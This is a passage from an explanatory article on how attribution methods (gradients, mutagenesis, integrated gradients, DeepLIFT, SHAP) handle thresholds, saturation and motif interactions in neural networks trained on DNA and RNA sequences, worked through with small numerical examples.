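Sasse and colleagues propose looking for interactions in sequences where the two methods disagree. But the methods can also disagree without an interaction, as they did in the sigmoid example, which involved a single letter and a curved output. Sasse and colleagues also found lower agreement in regions with low predicted accessibility, which may be unrelated to interactions.

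### Jumps at thresholds

In the AI-TAC experiments, agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for a version with ReLUs throughout, although it predicted as well as the main version, which used a smoother unit. A version with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, reached 0.66. Sasse and colleagues suggest that these layers make the gradient harder to compute accurately. More likely, the program computes the gradient correctly, but the gradient describes the model's response only up to the next threshold, and swapping a letter often crosses one.

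*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with one ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input. If the input is just below 10, the gradient is zero, so gradient × input is also zero. If the input is 10.01, the gradient is 1 and gradient × input is 10.01, although the unit's output is only 0.01. The remaining −10 is attributed to the constant that the unit subtracts, which an attribution map of the inputs doesn't show. A tiny change in the input therefore moves its score from 0 to about 10.

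They saw the consequences in simulated DNA, where they inserted motifs for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 into random sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to recognise which motifs were present. For every good match to a motif, they compared its total attribution score with its log odds, a measure of how closely it fits the motif. A useful score would rise steadily as the match improves, but gradient × input jumped at a log odds of about 7 and hardly distinguished the matches above that. Weak matches could therefore score far too high, such as a chance CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from TAL1's CAGATG.

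Because of thresholds, the gradient can also miss the effect of a mutation that creates a motif. Suppose a filter adds 2 for each letter matching UGCAUG, subtracts 11 and passes the result through a ReLU. A full match gives 12 − 11 = 1. With five matching letters the sum is −1, so the unit is off and every gradient through it is zero. The gradient then predicts no effect for any mutation, although putting in the missing letter would raise the unit's output from 0 to 1. The vitiligo variant that completes a CTCF site is an example of such a mutation. The gradient is least reliable for mutations that create motifs, though a trained network's gradient usually won't miss them this completely, because some of the network's many filters will respond to partial matches.

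Max-pooling causes a similar problem because only the position with the largest value receives any gradient during the backward pass. If a mutation elsewhere would give a different position the largest value, the gradient does not reflect that change.

How common these faults are depends on the task. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients avoids both saturation and threshold jumps by tracking the slope from a reference input to the actual one, so they concluded that neither problem is common on those images.

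### Slopes that point away from every real sequence

The four entries at each position of a one-hot table always add up to 1. Sets of four non-negative numbers with this property form a simplex, a flat shape whose corners are the four letters. All training and test data lie on this simplex. But the gradient has four components per position, and one of the directions it covers changes the sum of the entries. The data don't determine how the network behaves in that direction.

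Two networks can make the same prediction for every possible sequence and still have different saliency maps. Suppose we add 3 to all four weights at one position of a first-layer filter and subtract 3 from the filter's constant. Every real sequence has exactly one letter at that position, so the two changes cancel and the predictions stay the same. If one unit of the filter's output adds one unit to the final output, the gradients in the earlier example rise from 0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 0 to 3.5, 4.0, 5.5 and 3.0, and gradient × input for the G rises from 2.5 to 5.5. The differences between letters stay the same, so the estimated effects of swaps do too.

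Shrikumar and colleagues recommended in 2016 that people subtract the mean from the four weights at each filter position before calculating scores. Majdandzic and colleagues apply the subtraction to the gradient itself:

*G*corrected(*i*, *b*) = *G*(*i*, *b*) − ¼ Σ *G*(*i*, *c*)

where the sum runs over the four letters *c*. It follows from geometry. The direction that leaves the simplex is **n** = (½, ½, ½, ½), which has length 1. The part of the gradient along it is half the sum of the four components, and multiplying this by **n** gives a quarter of the sum, the mean, in each component. Removing that part leaves only the slopes within the simplex. In the example both sets of gradients become −0.5, 0, 1.5 and −1.0.

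Sasse and colleagues showed that the corrected score for the letter present equals the average of the four estimated swap effects with the sign reversed, where replacing the letter with itself counts as zero. A corrected gradient map therefore approximates the averaged mutagenesis map. Mutagenesis needs no correction because it uses only real sequences.

Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex to find out how common the problem is. In the example, the angle is 47° for the original network and 77° for the edited one. In the networks they trained, about 5% to 15% of the positions in a map had angles above 60°, and 20% to 40% had angles above 30°. Larger random starting weights led to larger angles, which suggests that part of the unwanted component is left over from before training.

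They tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences in which they knew the position of every motif, training each of four convolutional network designs 50 times. The maps improved consistently on three measures. One of these, cosine similarity, was almost certain to improve, because it compares the map with a true pattern whose four values at each position add up to zero. The component that the correction removes therefore contributed nothing to the match and only added to the length of the map's vector. The other two measures are stronger evidence because they test whether the scores of the letters present in the sequence separate motif positions from the background, which a correction could have made worse.

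The true map is unknown for real protein-binding data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks in its place. The correction moved individual maps towards this average, especially where the angles were large. Averaging cancels random differences between networks, so this result shows that the removed component was largely noise, but not that the corrected maps are right. The visible change was often small, and many of the largest angles were at positions with low scores. They still recommend always applying the correction, because it takes one line of code and they rarely saw it make a map look worse.

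### Accurate models with unstable slopes

A network can predict well and still have a gradient that changes abruptly from one input to the next, because training and testing use only its predictions at data points. Suppose we add a small ripple, 0.01 · sin(1000*t*), to an accurate model, where *t* is one entry of the input. No prediction changes by more than 0.01, and no mutagenesis score by more than 0.02. But the gradient with respect to *t* can change by up to 10, and this change swings between −10 and 10 every time *t* moves by about 0.003.

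For DNA and RNA, the correction of Majdandzic and colleagues only partly protects against this, and they name the smoothness of the learned function as a separate source of noise. The corrected gradient points along the simplex, but all real sequences are at its corners. There are no data between an A and a G, so a network's output can change in almost any way between them and still be correct at both.

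*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes an effect known as shattered gradients, in which gradients across the input space fluctuate more like white noise as networks get deeper. The paper suggests that scattered spots on an attribution map may therefore reflect how the gradient actually behaves. In ReLU networks, the slope changes whenever a unit turns on or off. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that two images can therefore have very different gradients even when a person can't tell them apart and the network classifies them the same way.

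The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5% to 20% of the range of the pixel values. Majdandzic and colleagues used 25 copies of each sequence, with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy tables lie off the simplex, so the average still needs the correction.

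Averaging removes ripples narrower than the noise but does little about curves on the scale of a whole letter swap. Replacing a letter moves its entry from 1 to 0, which is ten times as far as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves it. In the sigmoid example at *z* = 4, that noise would raise gradient × input only from 0.071 to about 0.076, while the true drop is 0.48.

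## Why do single-letter effects not add up to the effect of a motif?

The sum of single-letter effects leaves out the interactions between the letters. The effects of changing each letter of a six-letter motif can therefore sum to three times the motif's effect, or to zero even when the prediction depends on the motif. Correcting and smoothing a gradient does not fix this, because it can at best make the gradient match mutagenesis, which gives the exact effect of every single-letter change.

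### Removing two letters

Take two letters *i* and *j* of a sequence *x*, and let removing a letter mean replacing it with one particular letter that does not belong there. The drops in output are

*D*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

*D*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i* and *j*)

and *D*ⱼ likewise. Suppose we remove *i* first and *j* afterwards. The first removal costs *D*ᵢ. The second starts from a sequence that has already lost *i*, so it need not cost *D*ⱼ. The interaction is the difference between what removing *j* costs while *i* is present and what it costs once *i* has gone:

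*I*ᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*) − *f*(*x* without *j*) + *f*(*x* without *i* and *j*)

The second removal therefore costs *D*ⱼ − *I*ᵢⱼ, and the two together cost

*D*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ − *I*ᵢⱼ

The order doesn't matter, because swapping *i* and *j* leaves the interaction unchanged.

If the output needs both letters, removing either one might lower it by 3, and removing both might also lower it by 3. The interaction is then 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, because adding the single effects counts the same drop twice. If either letter is enough on its own, removing one might change nothing and removing both might lower the output by 3. The interaction is then 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, and the single effects add up to less than the joint effect. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) describes a pairwise mutagenesis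 score with the opposite sign, the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, which equals −*I*ᵢⱼ when effects are measured as drops.

### From two letters to a whole motif

For a group *S* of any size, the same reasoning gives

*D*(*S*) = Σ *D*ᵢ − Σ *I*ᵢⱼ + Σ *I*ᵢⱼₖ − …

Each sum runs over all groups of that size within *S*, and the signs alternate up to the interaction of all its letters together. The interaction of a group *T* is

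*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^|*U*| · *f*(*x* without *U*)

where *U* runs over every subset of *T*, including the empty one, and |*U*| is its number of letters. Mathematicians call this inclusion–exclusion. The same rule counts the people who belong to at least one of several clubs: add up the memberships, subtract the people shared by each pair of clubs, add back those shared by each three, and so on.

A six-letter motif has 6 single effects and 57 interactions: 15 for pairs, 20 for triples, 15 for groups of four, 6 for groups of five and 1 for all six. Mutagenesis measures only the single effects, and a gradient at best approximates them. The effect of the whole motif, *D*(*S*), cannot be calculated from the single effects alone. It can be found directly from two predictions, one with the motif and one without it, so there is no need to measure all 57 interactions.

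The single-letter effects add up correctly for every subset of the motif's letters only if all 57 interactions are zero, meaning the model is additive over the motif. Even when some interactions are not zero, the total for the whole motif can be right by accident. Suppose a unit outputs 6 when all six letters match, 5 when five match and 0 otherwise. Changing any one letter lowers the output by 1, so the six single effects add up to 6, which is also the drop from changing all six letters. But changing only two letters also lowers the output by 6, while the single effects predict a drop of 2.

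### A motif with a threshold

Let *m* be the number of letters at a site that match UGCAUG, and let the model's output be max(0, *m* − 4), a ReLU that is 0 for four matches or fewer. An intact motif gives an output of 2. Changing any one letter leaves five matches and lowers the output by 1, so the six single-letter effects add up to 6. Removing the whole motif lowers the output by 2, to 0.

Gradient × input gives the same wrong total. The ReLU is on and its slope is 1, so every letter scores 1, as it does in mutagenesis. A researcher who checked one method against the other would therefore not find the error.

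The sum is too large because the first two changes use up everything the motif contributes. After them the output is at zero and the other four letters have nothing left to lose, although each would have cost 1 if it had been the first to go. The full formula accounts for this:

| Letters in the group | Number of groups | Effect or interaction of each | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
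| 1 | 6 | 1 | +6 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | −1 | −20 |
| 4 | 15 | −2 | +30 |
| 5 | 6 | −3 | −18 |
| 6 | 1 | −4 | +4 |

The contributions add up to 2. All the pair interactions are zero, because the second change lowers the output by exactly as much as the first. Someone who measured every pair of letters in this motif would find no interaction and might conclude that the letters are additive, but the effects stop being additive when a third letter is changed.

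Koo and colleagues suggest replacing the motif with random letters, but this hardly changes the result. Of the 4,096 six-letter words, 18 match exactly five letters of UGCAUG and one matches all six, so the average output after a random replacement is 20/4,096, or about 0.005.

Real binding sites have a similar floor. In the simplest model of binding, the occupied fraction at protein concentration *c* is *c* / (*c* + *K*), where *K* is the concentration for half occupancy. With the values Ye and colleagues measured, 1.6 nanomolar for UGCAUGU and above 17 micromolar for UGAAUGU, the intact site would be about 91% occupied at 16 nanomolar and the altered one less than 0.1%. Replacing the C alone removes nearly all the site's occupancy, so if replacing another letter alone also lowers occupancy, the single effects add up to more than the effect of replacing the whole motif.

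In a network, such interactions come from the nonlinear units. As Nagai and colleagues point out, a single convolutional layer adds up its inputs across positions. Deeper stacks can learn how motifs depend on their flanks and on one another. Nagai and colleagues also report that first-layer filters learn stable motifs only under strong constraints, such as large pooling or highly nonlinear activations that amplify the signal and suppress the background. Such a design can make the filters easier to interpret, but it can also move the sum of the letter scores further from the motif's effect. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when no letters of a six-letter motif match, and its output doubles with each match. A full match gives 2⁶ = 64 and one mismatch gives 32, so the six single-letter effects are 32 each and add up to 192. Removing the whole motif lowers the output by only 63.

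### Two copies under one ceiling

If the sequence has two intact copies of the motif, each contributing 2 as before, and the summed output is capped at 2, the sum is 4 and the output is 2. Changing one letter in either copy lowers the sum to 3 but leaves the output at 2, so every single-letter effect in both copies is zero. Every gradient is zero too, because the output is flat when the sum is above the cap.

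Removing one copy entirely lowers the sum to 2, which also leaves the output unchanged. Removing both lowers the sum to 0 and reduces the output by 2. If *A* and *B* are the two copies, their interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, and the formula gives *D* = 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so the entire effect comes from the interaction.

Changing two letters at a time does not change the output, because the sum stays at 2 or more. The smallest change that affects the output is three letters, two in one copy and one in the other, which brings the sum to 1. Of the 220 ways to choose three of the twelve letters, 180 have this form. The other 40 take all three letters from the same copy and have no effect.

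This is called saturation. The output has reached its maximum, so changing one input no longer moves it. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated it in 2017 with a network of two inputs, *i*₁ and *i*₂. A hidden unit computes *h* = max(0, 1 − *i*₁ − *i*₂), and the output is *y* = 1 − *h*. When both inputs are 1, *h* is 0 and *y* is 1. Setting just one input to 0 changes neither value, but setting both to 0 lowers *y* to 0. The gradient is also zero when both inputs are 1, because *h* is flat wherever the inputs add up to more than 1. The two copies of UGCAUG behave like these two inputs, except that each copy is six letters long.

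Greenside and colleagues describe the same problem in regulatory DNA as buffering. They note that several copies of a motif in one sequence can buffer each other, and mutagenesis then fails to highlight features that matter to the prediction.

Buffering can also be partial. If the cap is 3 instead of 2, the intact sequence gives an output of 3. Changing one letter lowers the sum from 4 to 3, which leaves the output unchanged and the map still blank. But removing one whole copy now lowers the output to 2, so each motif has an effect of 1 even though each of its letters has an effect of 0.

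A zero on such a map is still the right answer for a geneticist whose patient has a mutation in one of two fully buffered copies of UGCAUG. But it would be wrong to conclude from the blank map that the prediction doesn't depend on UGCAUG, because the output would be zero without the motif.

### Start codons that mask one another

A trained network shows this masking in messenger RNA, the RNA from which ribosomes make protein. Ribosomes begin at a start codon, AUG. An extra AUG in the 5′ UTR, the stretch before the protein's own start codon, can divert ribosomes and so repress production of the protein. *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks* (Linder, La Fleur and colleagues, 2022) points out that if two such AUGs can each repress the protein alone, both will wrongly appear irrelevant under mutagenesis.

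They examined Optimus 5-Prime, a convolutional network that predicts from the 5′ UTR how many ribosomes an RNA carries on average. One of the rules it has to capture concerns pairs. An upstream start codon followed by a stop codon in the same reading frame typically represses translation, while a start or a stop by itself does not. Linder and colleagues built artificial 5′ UTRs with one or two such starts and one or two such stops, where every start could pair with every stop. If we count repression as 1 when at least one start and one stop remain, and as 0 otherwise, the rule gives these losses of repression:

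| Starts | Stops | Remove one start | Remove one stop | Remove all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With one start and one stop, both should stand out on a map, but their individual effects add up to twice their joint effect. With a second stop, neither stop appears on the map, and only the start remains. With two starts and two stops, the map should be blank.

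Linder and colleagues checked how many of each attribution method's highest-scoring letters fell on the starts and stops. With one start and one stop, nearly all the methods were accurate. As the number of overlapping pairs grew, a method that searches for whole sets of positions often did considerably better than the others. In an example with several stops, the stops masked one another from many of the methods that measure only the effects of small changes. A trained network can therefore learn redundancy strong enough to make single-letter scores fail. The researchers put the redundancy into these sequences themselves, so the result doesn't show how often natural sequences have it.

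They also describe a human variant, rs1160558441, which creates a new upstream AUG inside a start–stop pair that already represses translation. Optimus 5-Prime predicts that the variant has no effect, because either element alone is enough for repression. For the same reason, mutagenesis of the variant sequence highlights neither the new AUG nor the old pair's AUG. It would be misleading to read this blank map as showing that the new AUG is inert. If a further mutation destroyed the old pair, the new AUG would, by the same logic, keep translation repressed.

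RNA-binding proteins can also have highly redundant binding sites, so a single mutation may not be enough to change the predicted binding, according to the review *Deep Learning for Elucidating Modifications to RNA*.

### A motif without its partner

A motif can also disappear from the map because something else in the sequence is missing. Suppose the model multiplies the outputs of two motifs, each equal to max(0, *m* − 4). With both intact, the model outputs 2 × 2 = 4. If one is intact and the other has three wrong letters, the model outputs 2 × 0 = 0.

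In the damaged sequence, changing any single letter leaves the output at 0. Changing a letter of the intact motif lowers its unit's output from 2 to 1, but this is multiplied by the partner's output of 0, and 1 × 0 is still 0. Correcting one wrong letter in the partner brings it to four matches, too few to turn its unit on. The gradient is also zero, because the slope for each letter of the intact motif is multiplied by the partner's output of 0, and the partner's unit has a slope of 0.

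The next table shows how the map fades as the partner deteriorates.

| Wrong letters in the partner | Output | Loss from changing a letter of the intact motif | Loss from changing a matching letter of the partner | Gain from correcting a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two letters are wrong, a map of losses alone is blank, but a map that includes gain scores still marks the two places where a correction would turn the partner on. When three letters are wrong, both maps are blank, even though correcting two of the letters would raise the output to 2 and correcting all three would raise it to 4.

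Here, removing all six letters of the intact motif also leaves the output at 0, so the single-letter effects correctly add up to the motif's effect and every interaction among these removals is zero. The map accurately shows what removing letters does to this prediction, but it cannot show that the network recognises the motif and would respond strongly if the partner motif were present. A researcher could learn that from the map of another sequence in which both motifs are intact.

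Greenside and colleagues simulated this structure with 60,000 random DNA sequences of 200 letters. A third received one or two copies of the motif of the protein ELF1, a third one or two copies of the SIX5 motif, and a third both kinds. Only the sequences with both kinds were labelled positive, and the network classified held-out sequences with 100% accuracy. It must therefore give a low output to a sequence with only ELF1 sites, however closely they match the motif, so removing them can hardly lower the predicted probability further. The data also contain buffering. In a positive sequence with two ELF1 sites and one SIX5 site, losing one ELF1 site doesn't change the correct label, while losing the SIX5 site does.

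Linder and colleagues' rule for the 5′ UTR has the same form, because an upstream stop codon has no effect unless a start codon in the same frame precedes it.

Gradients can miss a motif even when its partner is present and both matter. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the output is 2, and slightly changing the 3 does not affect the output. Gradient × input therefore assigns 2 to the smaller input and 0 to the larger, although setting either one to 0 would make the output 0. One of their tasks was to recognise simulated DNA sequences that contained both GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. In some of those sequences, gradient × input gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less.

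### Why no other letter scores would fit

One might hope to repair the single effects by sharing out the joint effect more cleverly. For two interacting letters this can't succeed. Suppose we give them the scores *a* and *b* and ask for three things: *a* should equal *D*ᵢ, *b* should equal *D*ⱼ, and *a* + *b* should equal *D*ᵢⱼ. The three errors satisfy

(*D*ᵢ − *a*) + (*D*ⱼ − *b*) − (*D*ᵢⱼ − *a* − *b*) = *D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ − *D*ᵢⱼ = *I*ᵢⱼ

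The scores *a* and *b* cancel, so the sizes of the three errors add up to at least the size of the interaction, whatever values we choose. With mutagenesis, the single effects are correct and the whole error is in the joint effect. Methods that divide up the total, such as Shapley values, match the joint effect but have errors in the single effects.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for larger groups. It splits the inputs, each either 0 or 1, into three equal groups and considers a function that adds two products, one of all the inputs in the first two groups and one of all the inputs in the last two. The function thus recognises two patterns that share their middle part. Each input gets one score. The error for a subset of inputs is the gap between the sum of their scores and the function's rise when they switch from 0 to 1 while the rest stay at 0. No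 choice of scores can bring the total error over all subsets below a certain bound, which the paper finds by treating the search for the best scores as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

They also calculated the bound for growing numbers of inputs, found that it rises roughly exponentially, and concluded that scoring inputs separately is fundamentally inadequate for high-dimensional data. But the number of subsets grows faster than the bound, so the growth is less alarming than it sounds. With 12 inputs there are 4,096 subsets, and giving every input a score of zero produces a total error of only 32, because the function is zero unless a whole pattern is switched on. That is less than 0.01 per subset on average. The error is concentrated in the few subsets that contain a complete pattern, which are the ones that matter to someone looking for motifs.

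Their second theorem shows that if a function is a sum of *m* products, *m* group scores are enough to reproduce the effect of every subset exactly. In the example, two scores suffice, one for each pattern. You et al. attribute the difficulty to correlated features, but the proof depends on inputs being multiplied together, whether or not they tend to occur together in the data. The theorem also assumes that the groups match the products exactly, so one has to know or find the patterns first.

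### When the effects do add up

Interactions need not be large. A network with thousands of ReLUs can still compute something close to a sum over the inputs that matter. ResidualBind, for example, largely adds up the contributions of separate binding sites. If a model is additive over a six-letter motif, the motif's 18 mutagenesis scores predict the output for all 4,096 words that could stand in its place, with the rest of the sequence unchanged. The effect of removing the motif is then the sum of six of these scores, one for the replacement made at each position, and as Koo and colleagues acknowledge, measuring the whole motif would add little.

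Even when the effects of separate motifs add up, the effects of the letters within each motif may not. Without the cap, the two copies of UGCAUG in the earlier example give an output of 4. Removing either copy lowers the output by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4, so the effects of the copies add up. But each of the twelve letters still has a single-letter effect of 1, and those effects sum to 12 rather than 4.

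Even when each interaction is small, single-letter effects may not add up to the motif's effect, because the interactions accumulate. Suppose each letter of a motif has an effect of 1 on its own, each pair of letters has an interaction that reduces the combined effect by 0.1, and there are no interactions among three or more letters. In a six-letter motif, the 15 pairs reduce the total effect from 6 to 4.5. In a 20-letter motif, the 190 pairs reduce it from 20 to 1.

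An additive model can also fit well across many sequences but poorly at the strongest sites, as Ye and colleagues' model of RBFOX binding did for GCAUG. Researchers usually draw attribution maps for sequences with high predictions, so they may be looking at the sites where additivity fails.

Some interactions arise only from the scale on which effects are measured. Suppose two sites each add 4 to a sum *z*, and the network turns *z* into a probability with the sigmoid σ. With both sites present, the probability is σ(8) = 0.9997. Removing one site lowers it to σ(4) = 0.982, a drop of 0.018, and removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of almost 0.5. The two single effects add up to only about 7% of the joint effect. Measured on *z*, the effects are additive, because removing one site lowers *z* by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8. Greenside and colleagues use *z* rather than the probability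 for their classification networks, which removes this source of interaction. Nagai and colleagues warn more generally that an apparent interaction may only reflect aggregated additive effects.

Changing the scale of the output cannot restore the difference between one site and two if a ceiling inside the network has already removed it. It also cannot recover the effect of a motif whose partner is missing. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but without the partner the output is 0, which has no logarithm.

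One can check a motif directly with one more prediction, by removing all its letters together and comparing the drop in output with the sum of their single effects. A clear gap proves that the letters interact. Agreement is weaker evidence that they don't, because interactions can cancel, as they did for the unit that outputs 6, 5 or 0. Also removing half of that unit's motif would have revealed the interaction, since removing three letters lowers the output by 6, while their single effects add up to 3. Even this stricter check misses the interaction between two fully buffered copies of a motif, because every letter scores zero and removing half a copy or a whole copy doesn't change the output. To see their effect, one has to remove both copies together or test one copy in a sequence that contains no other.

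## Do methods that compare with a reference input solve the problem?

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP solve part of the problem. They score each input by its contribution to the change in output between a neutral input, called the reference or baseline, and the sequence under study. They can therefore give non-zero scores when the output has saturated, and their scores add up to the total change in output. But they divide the effect of each interaction among the inputs involved, so the map doesn't show whether any inputs interacted.

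The saturated two-input network from earlier, whose output is the sum of its inputs capped at 1, is a convenient test because mutagenesis and the gradient both assign zero to both inputs at (1, 1).

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient over a series of inputs that lead from the reference to the actual input. For an input *x* and a reference *x′*, the score of entry *i* is

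IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*) moves in a straight line from the reference to *x*. The integral is the average slope along that line. Multiplying that average by the distance the entry has moved gives a change in output.

With the reference (0, 0), the points on the line are (α, α). The saturated network's output is 2α until α reaches ½, and 1 after that. Its slope with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and each input scores ½. The method also corrects the score in the earlier example, where a single letter saturates a sigmoid at *z* = 4. The letter now scores 0.482, the full drop in output, instead of the 0.07 from gradient × input.

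The two scores of ½ add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference. This property is called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

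The straight line is one of many routes from the reference to the input, and other routes give different scores with the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer it because it is the only single route that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. For DNA, though, the points along the line are tables with fractions of letters, so the scores depend partly on how the network responds to inputs unlike any it saw in training.

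### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT gets a similar result from a single backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the reference and on the actual input and record the difference Δ in the value of every unit. The contributions *C* of the units *xᵢ* that feed a unit *t* must then satisfy

Σ *C*(*xᵢ*, *t*) = Δ*t*

They call this summation-to-delta. A multiplier is a contribution divided by Δ*xᵢ*. Multipliers replace slopes, and the program passes them back through the layers with a chain rule.

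In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its Δ. For a unit with a single input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output divided by the change in input. The hidden unit of the saturated network receives 1 − *i*₁ − *i*₂, which falls from 1 at the reference to −1, and each input contributes −1 to this change. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is −1 / −2 = ½, and each input contributes −½. The final output is 1 minus the hidden unit, so each input contributes ½ to it.

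The Rescale rule also removes the jump at a threshold. If a ReLU subtracts 10 from an input of 10.01, the rule gives that input a score of 0.01, while gradient × input gives it 10.01.

The rule can still assign the whole output to one of two inputs that both matter. This happens in the earlier network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, when the inputs are 3 and 2 and the reference is (0, 0). The network computes min(*i*₁, *i*₂) as *i*₁ − max(0, *i*₁ − *i*₂). The ReLU receives 3 − 2 = 1 and passes it on unchanged, so its multiplier is 1. The first input therefore contributes 3 to the ReLU's output, and subtracting this from its direct contribution of 3 leaves 0. The second input gets the whole output of 2. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the second input is the smaller one all along the line from the reference to the input.

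Shrikumar and colleagues' RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative contributions to a unit and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added. The +3 raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if it is added first, and from 0 to 1 if it is added after the −2, so its average effect is 2. The −2 changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output from 3 to 1 if it is added second, so its average effect is −1. The first input now scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the second also scores 1.

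A drawback of DeepLIFT, which integrated gradients avoids, is that its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare max(0, max(0, *x*₁) − 1 − max(0, *x*₂)) with max(0, max(0, *x*₁ − 1) − max(0, *x*₂)), which are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with the reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives *x*₁ and *x*₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP scores also depend only on the function.

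### SHAP and Deep SHAP

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its players. One switches the inputs from their background values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. An input's score is the average change in output when its turn comes:

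φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *M* is the number of inputs, *S* runs over all sets of inputs that leave out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest come from a background. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The background can be one reference or an average over many examples.

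The saturated network's two inputs can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input's average score is ½.

Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive scores meet three requirements. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation because, even with one input per position, a 41-letter RNA has 2⁴¹ combinations, about 2.2 trillion. Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of these combinations.

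Deep SHAP is faster. It calculates Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's multipliers. For a max-pooling unit that receives 5, 4 and 0, with a reference of zeros, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, whereas the gradient is nonzero only for the 5. The result for a whole network is approximate because multiplying the components' scores together treats the network as linear.

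### One map for three mechanisms

Three models each take two inputs, which can be 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and the third model outputs the average of the inputs. All three output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

| Model | Output with one input left | Scores from removing one input | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
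| AND | 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Average | ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models, and so are the scores from any other method that treats interchangeable inputs alike and whose scores add up to 1. Removing one input at a time distinguishes the models, but the resulting scores don't add up to 1 for AND or for OR.

For two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of what an input adds when it comes last, *D*ᵢ, and what it adds when it comes first, *D*ᵢ − *I*ᵢⱼ. This gives

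φᵢ = *D*ᵢ − ½ *I*ᵢⱼ

Each input's Shapley score includes half of the interaction between the two inputs, so one cannot recover the interaction from φᵢ alone. With more inputs, each member of a three-way interaction gets a third of it, each member of a four-way interaction gets a quarter, and so on. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that integrated gradients does not address interactions between inputs. In the two-input case, a mutagenesis map alongside the Shapley map would help, since an input's scores in the two maps differ by half the interaction.

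Scores that hide an interaction can also lead people to choose the wrong intervention. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the −3 it adds if it comes second. When people divided up the credit themselves, their answers matched SHAP much more closely than the other methods in the comparison. Yet treating only the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, while someone who reads the cough's value of 1 as its effect would expect the score to fall.

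### The test on simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on artificial sequences with planted motifs. In the 2016 version, a positive sequence of 200 letters contained both GATA and CAGATG, and a negative one contained only one of them, once or twice. The network classified held-out sequences with an AUC of 0.907. In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both motifs, but gradient × input missed GATA.

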